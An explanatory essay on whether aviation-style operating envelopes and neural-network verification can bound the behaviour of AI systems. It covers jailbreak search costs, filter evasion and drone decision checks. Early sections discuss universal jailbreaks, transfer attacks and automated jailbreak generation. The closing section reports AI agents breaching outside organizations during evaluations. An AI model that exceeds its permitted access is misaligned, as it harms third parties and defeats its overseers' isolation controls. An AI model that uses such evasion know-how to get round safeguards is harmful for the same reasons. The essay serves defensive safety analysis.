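OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. In effect, this relies on adversaries having limited resources instead of limiting what the model can do. Ehghaghi and colleagues recommend the same goal, since an adversary will probably not bother with an attack that takes more resources than it is worth. An operating envelope based on this goal would guarantee that making the system fail takes at least a stated amount of time, effort or money.

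Testing can't guarantee that finding a jailbreak will take some minimum amount of effort. If an expert finds one in six hours, the easiest one would take that expert at most six hours, and there may be a much easier one that the expert missed. A search that finds nothing doesn't establish a minimum either, for the same reason that search methods in flight clearance can't prove an aircraft safe. With GPT-5.6, for example, the best attack from 700,000 processor-hours of searching no longer worked after OpenAI's changes, but human testers with good information kept finding others within hours.

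Searching also takes much less effort per user when people share what they find. If a jailbreak takes six hours to develop, the next user only has to copy it. Divided among 1,000 users, six hours comes to about 22 seconds each. Aircraft have no equivalent, because breaking one wing doesn't weaken any others. A universal jailbreak also spreads the effort over many harmful requests. Adversaries can sometimes search on a different model from the one they plan to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and these succeeded on 15 percent of requests to a newer one with 8 billion. More computation hardly raised that figure, so the smaller model was only a limited substitute.

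Automation could lower the cost of finding jailbreaks again. AISI's *Blog* announced in February 2026 that its researchers had an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert time is scarce, but anyone with enough money can rent more processors and run searches in parallel. If automated search becomes as good as AISI's testers, the cost will depend mainly on the price of computation and much less on the number of skilled attackers.

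Developers can make attacks harder again. They can fix a jailbreak once they know about it, which makes a public one less useful, and OpenAI says it continues to search for jailbreaks and respond to reports after release. Developers can also suspend accounts that repeatedly ask for forbidden help, so an adversary who needs thousands of attempts has to keep finding new accounts. These measures do little about a jailbreak that its owner keeps secret and uses sparingly, and they don't work for a model whose weights are public, because its developer can't recall the copies or watch how people use them.

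The effort needed to find a failure is therefore a useful measurement, as long as testers state the date, the kind of harm, the access they had and the methods they tried. They have to repeat the measurement after every significant change to the model and every advance in attack methods. It can't serve as an operating envelope in the aviation sense, because the boundary moves whenever someone publishes a jailbreak or improves a search program. Even if the measurement were reliable, the effort required would deter only some adversaries. Six hours of expert work may discourage a curious teenager, but a criminal group or a government can easily manage that.

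## Does narrowing the task restore a checkable envelope?

A language model learns its behavior from data and accepts any text, whereas engineers write a conventional flight control law, which receives only a few physical quantities. If nobody can bound the model's worst case because its behavior is learned, narrowing the task won't help much. If the reason is that the model accepts any text, a developer could recover something like a flight envelope by restricting what the system receives or what it may do.

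### A learned system with five inputs

Researchers developed 45 neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each network is learned, but its input is limited to five numbers: the distance and direction to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system follows the advice with the lowest score.

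Because the network has only five inputs, an engineer can describe a whole class of encounters by giving a range for each input, which defines a five-dimensional box. The engineer can then state a property that the network must satisfy everywhere in the box. For example, when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must never get the lowest score. The box contains infinitely many encounters, so simulations can't prove the property holds unless the engineer also knows how fast the scores can change between the simulated encounters.

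In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that could prove properties of this kind. The ACAS Xu networks were about ten times as large as those that earlier methods could handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original run times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs did not finish.

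### How such a proof works

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 artificial neurons in six layers. A neuron combines its inputs into a number z and outputs max(0, z), which is either z or zero. Once we fix which neurons output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, and its largest value over a box of inputs is easy to find. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible on-off patterns, too many for a verifier, the program that looks for a proof, to try one by one.

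Verifiers avoid most of this work by calculating bounds that hold for many patterns at once. For example, suppose a network has one input, x, between −1 and 1. Neuron A computes max(0, x), neuron B computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so a crude upper bound on the sum is 2, which is too high to prove this. The verifier then splits the range at zero. When x ≥ 0, B outputs zero, so the sum is at most 1. When x ≤ 0, A outputs zero and the sum is again at most 1, which completes the proof for every x in the range.

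Researchers call this branch and bound. The flight clearance example with the parameter p used the same procedure, and there too the number of pieces could grow exponentially.

Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. The crude bound was too high because it let A and B both reach 1, although no single x makes that happen. Modern verifiers keep track of such connections by enclosing each neuron's output between straight lines. If z can range from l, below zero, to u, above zero, then

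max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

This gives (x + 1)/2 for A and (1 − x)/2 for B. Their sum is 1 for every x, so the verifier proves the property without splitting anything.

α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2025 and 2026, carries such lines through all the layers and adjusts their slopes to tighten the bounds. It splits the problem where the bounds are still too loose. Many verifiers also search for counterexamples, so they combine the sufficient methods and search methods of flight clearance. One of them, PyRAT, always reaches a true or false verdict on networks of this type if it has enough time, according to its developers in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 organizers allowed 116 seconds for the ACAS Xu problems, which once took up to several days each.

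Learning therefore doesn't rule out a certificate. Proving the ACAS Xu properties still falls well short of proving that two aircraft will never collide, because each property covers one kind of mistake in one box of inputs, and a collision also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. Some verification problems in the 2026 competition do include movement. They join a network to the equations of the system it controls, and the verifier must determine whether the system stays safe when it starts from any state in a bounded region. These systems have two to six state variables.

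### Larger networks, smaller regions

The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, compared with 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. That total mixes easy problems with hard ones, and the fact that a large network was included doesn't mean that any program proved much about it.

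The size of the region a proof covers also matters. The network with 138 million parameters is about ten thousand times larger than ACAS Xu, but its certified envelope would be much smaller. It classifies photographs, and a proof would show only that small changes to one particular photograph cannot alter the label. An ACAS Xu proof can cover every encounter within wide ranges of distance and speed.

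Even these small regions can be hard to verify. One of the competition's image classifiers, trained to be easy to certify, labeled 85 percent of its test pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60 percent that no change of up to 2/255 in each brightness value would cause a mistake. On 14 percent of the pictures, it reached no answer within 1,000 seconds. A similar classifier labeled 58 percent of pictures correctly, and the verifier could certify 35 percent for changes of up to 8/255.

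Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which is harder to verify than a simple network. The competition included two transformers for images, with at most three layers and 76,000 parameters. Their designers had kept them small and replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues also cite a first attempt to extend such methods to GPT models. Even with a faster verifier, someone would still have to specify a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The condition for ACAS Xu is a comparison between five scores, but nobody has a formula for deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful.

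Developers can sometimes shrink a large input space by changing what counts as an input. One problem set concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Verifying it for every possible image would be hopeless, so researchers put an image generator in front of it. The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the center line, its heading error, and two that represent variations in the surroundings. A verifier can then check the combined network over ranges of these four numbers instead of pixel values. The proof holds for every image the generator can produce within those ranges, but a real camera may produce others, for instance when the lens is dirty.

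A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that issued it. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. Another verifier did so 955 times, partly because of a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, so a verdict can be wrong very close to the boundary. Ladner and colleagues want competitors to eventually supply proofs that other software can check.

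### The domain of a learned component

A proof about a box of inputs is useful only if the system's inputs stay in the box or something detects when they leave. Engineers therefore define an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which they intend a system to work and argue that it is safe. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) shows how to define one for a learned aircraft component, using a flight envelope as an example.

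The envelope gives the combinations of altitude and Mach number at which the whole aircraft may fly. A component that works only during takeoff needs a small part of it, which Kaakai and colleagues set at Mach 0 to 0.4 and −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Suppose the developers have too little data from takeoffs below sea level to train a model for them, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. The component, which consists of the model and the ordinary software around it, still has to handle a takeoff at −500 feet, for example by passing control to a conventional program. The aircraft, the component and the model therefore each have their own domain. In this example, the model's domain lies inside the component's, which lies inside the aircraft's.

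Kaakai and colleagues sort the conditions that a component may meet into categories. The examples in the table refer to the model's domain.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One variable at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Corner case | Several variables at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
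| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet |
| Inlier | Outside, but a data error moves it inside | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside only because the domain leaves out a relevant variable | Takeoff in unusually warm air |

Whether a point is nominal or an edge case depends on which domain the engineer is considering, the model's or the component's. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the component, whose domain continues below sea level. Some corner cases never occur. An aircraft can't begin its takeoff at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet, because no airport has a runway that high.

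The model has to behave correctly at the edges and feasible corners, and software can detect outliers by comparing altitude and Mach number with their limits. Novelties are much harder to detect. If the domain lists only those two variables, a takeoff in unusually warm air can look nominal even though the training data contained nothing like it. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a monitor may be unable to detect such a case, because engineers who knew how to detect it would have added the missing variable to the domain. They suggest searching more thoroughly for missing variables during development and checking whether the model's output stays within a plausible range. The rudder reversals of American Airlines 587 exposed a similar gap in the certification rules.

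### Drawing the domain from data

Experts usually write an operational design domain by hand. This gets hard when variables interact, as when the safe landing speed depends on weather and visibility. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the domain from recorded operations instead.

Their method gives each recorded condition i a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition x, it combines these values into an overall affinity:

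α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded conditions contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer decides how often the domain may wrongly exclude a valid condition and tests candidate thresholds on records kept aside. If the developer also has examples of conditions that don't belong, the method narrows the nearby functions until they all fall outside the domain.

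Christensen and colleagues tested this on data from two early versions of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The vertical version advises on climbing and descending, and the horizontal version advises on turning. The researchers used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical version and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and compared the resulting domains with the known correct ones on a million test points each. More than 99 percent of the points the method admitted belonged to the correct domain. But with a threshold meant to exclude 10 percent of valid conditions, it excluded 41 percent of the correct domain's test points in the vertical case and 54 percent in the horizontal one.

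The two kinds of exclusion rate differ because they refer to different distributions. The 10 percent applies to future flights that resemble the recorded ones, while the test points also came from parts of the domain that the recorded flights never visited. Excluding unfamiliar conditions is a sensible precaution, but it makes the component unavailable in many conditions it was meant to handle.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the records include dangerous conditions that nobody marked as dangerous, the domain will include them too. Developers therefore still need a separate argument that the system is safe within the domain. For a small network, that argument could include proofs like those available for ACAS Xu.

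### When the input is text

Altitude and Mach number make it easy to decide whether a flight condition is inside the domain, but no comparable measurements define "questions about medicines". A developer who wants to restrict a chatbot to that subject needs a classifier to filter prompts. The classifier must itself accept any text, including text written to make it misclassify a prompt, so the system as a whole still has an unrestricted input space.

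Christensen and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with aircraft data. They excluded neural networks that detect unfamiliar inputs from their study because such a detector would need its own training, safety argument and operational design domain. Because their data had only a few physical variables, they could use a fixed formula instead. No comparable formula separates medical questions from other requests disguised as medical questions.

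Some researchers have tried to prove properties of text classifiers, as in the competition's safeNLP problems. One classifier deals with questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and another with medical queries. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduce to 30. A network of about 4,000 parameters then assigns the sentence to one of two classes. The researchers write variants of a sentence with typing errors, changed words and different phrasing, and draw the smallest box that contains all the variants in the 30-dimensional space. The verifier has to prove that the network assigns the correct label to every point in the box. Each of the 1,080 problems has a time limit of 20 seconds.

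The safeNLP proposal suggests using verified classifiers as filters for larger language systems. A proof for one box covers any rewording that lands in it, even one that nobody has tried. But the proof doesn't cover the language model that converts text into numbers, which determines whether a rewording lands in the box. An adversary can look for wording that keeps the meaning but falls outside every verified box. The impossibility results for filters don't show that this search must succeed against a discontinuous classifier, but the developer has no proof that it will fail.

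Limiting a model to medical questions still leaves far too many inputs to test, even if users ask only sensible ones. To make the envelope checkable, the developer has to restrict the form of the input. A form with four menus of 20 options each allows 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations, and the developer could run the model on all of them at temperature zero and store the approved answers. Adding a 20-token text field, with a vocabulary of 200,000, would multiply the number of possible inputs by about 10¹⁰⁶.

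Replacing the text field with menus removes much of the reason for using a language model, since users can no longer describe a situation that the designer didn't foresee. Domain certification lets users keep the text field, but it doesn't make the answers on the permitted subject safe.

### Limits on what the system may do

A developer can also accept open inputs and restrict the system's actions. In *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tried this with small drones that search for missing people. A conventional safety envelope keeps a drone inside a permitted area and away from obstacles, but the drone can still fly safely to the wrong place and waste time that the missing person may not have. A cognition envelope adds a check on whether a decision makes sense given the evidence and the available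 resources.

When a drone photographs a possible clue, such as a child's mittens, an OpenAI model describes it, judges its relevance and proposes one or more named areas to search next. Separate software then estimates how likely the missing person is to be in each area. It rates each small cell of the map on whether the person could have walked there from the last known position in the time available, given the terrain, and on how strongly features such as trails, buildings and shorelines tend to attract lost people. It multiplies the two values for each cell, adds up the results across each area κ and adjusts for the area's size to get a score q(κ).

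The software compares the proposed area with the alternatives by its percentile rank and by the ratio

ρ = q(proposed area) / q(best area)

The ratio is necessary because an area can rank near the top and still be far less likely than the best one. The software accepts the plan if both numbers are high enough. If they aren't, but at least one reaches a lower threshold, it refers the plan to a person. Otherwise it rejects the plan. The thresholds are less strict when the probabilities are spread over many areas. A further check covers the time and battery power the plan would use.

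Three team members who hadn't worked on the software wrote ten search scenarios to test it, two for each of five regions of the United States. Each scenario had seven variants, with changes such as a damaged clue, an irrelevant clue or different weather. In two of the variants, the clue lay far from the person's last known position. The researchers ran every variant with elapsed times of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 90 minutes. That makes 350 tests, although the results section lists 360.

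The model handled the clues themselves well. It rejected all ten irrelevant ones and recognized 47 of 50 relevant ones. When the probability software ignored the new clue, the envelope treated the resulting search plans as follows:

| Position of the clue | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Far from the last known position | 26% | 30% | 44% |

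The envelope was clearly stricter with distant clues. When the software accounted for the clue before evaluating the plan, it accepted more plans in both groups.

These figures show how often the envelope intervened, but not how often it was right, because the tests didn't establish which plans would have found the person. A distant clue may be a good reason to redirect a search. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues note that they used written scenarios instead of real missions and made no comparison with a model that checks its own work. They also note that an error in the envelope could let bad decisions through unnoticed.

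Updating the probabilities also makes the check less independent of the language model. The software raises the probability around a clue if the model rates the clue at least moderately relevant. If the model mistakes a stranger's glove for the child's, that error enters the calculation meant to catch the model's errors. Someone could exploit this by planting a false clue.

Still, the drone's envelope is easier to test than a prompt filter. It checks a choice from a list of named areas, using a map, a position, a time and a few other quantities. Engineers could test that calculation with the methods of flight clearance, however strange the photograph that led to the choice. The conventional safety envelope is stronger in one respect. If it physically prevents the drone from leaving the permitted area, it works for any input without having to detect bad decisions.

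Developers try to get the same protection for AI agents (models that can run programs and use other software) by isolating them from outside systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, and in August OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* described how its agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, an outside company. These incidents happened in the developers' own tests, so such failures don't require a user with a jailbreak. Isolation limits the harm only if engineers build it correctly and cover every route out.

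Such a limit is easier to check than the model, because the rules that block a network connection are ordinary software. The limit also has to be tight enough to restrict harmful actions. A drone that can only choose a search area has few ways to do harm, but an agent that may send email or run code can take actions as varied as the text it writes. If the developer's limit permits all of those actions, an attacker can use any of them without crossing it.
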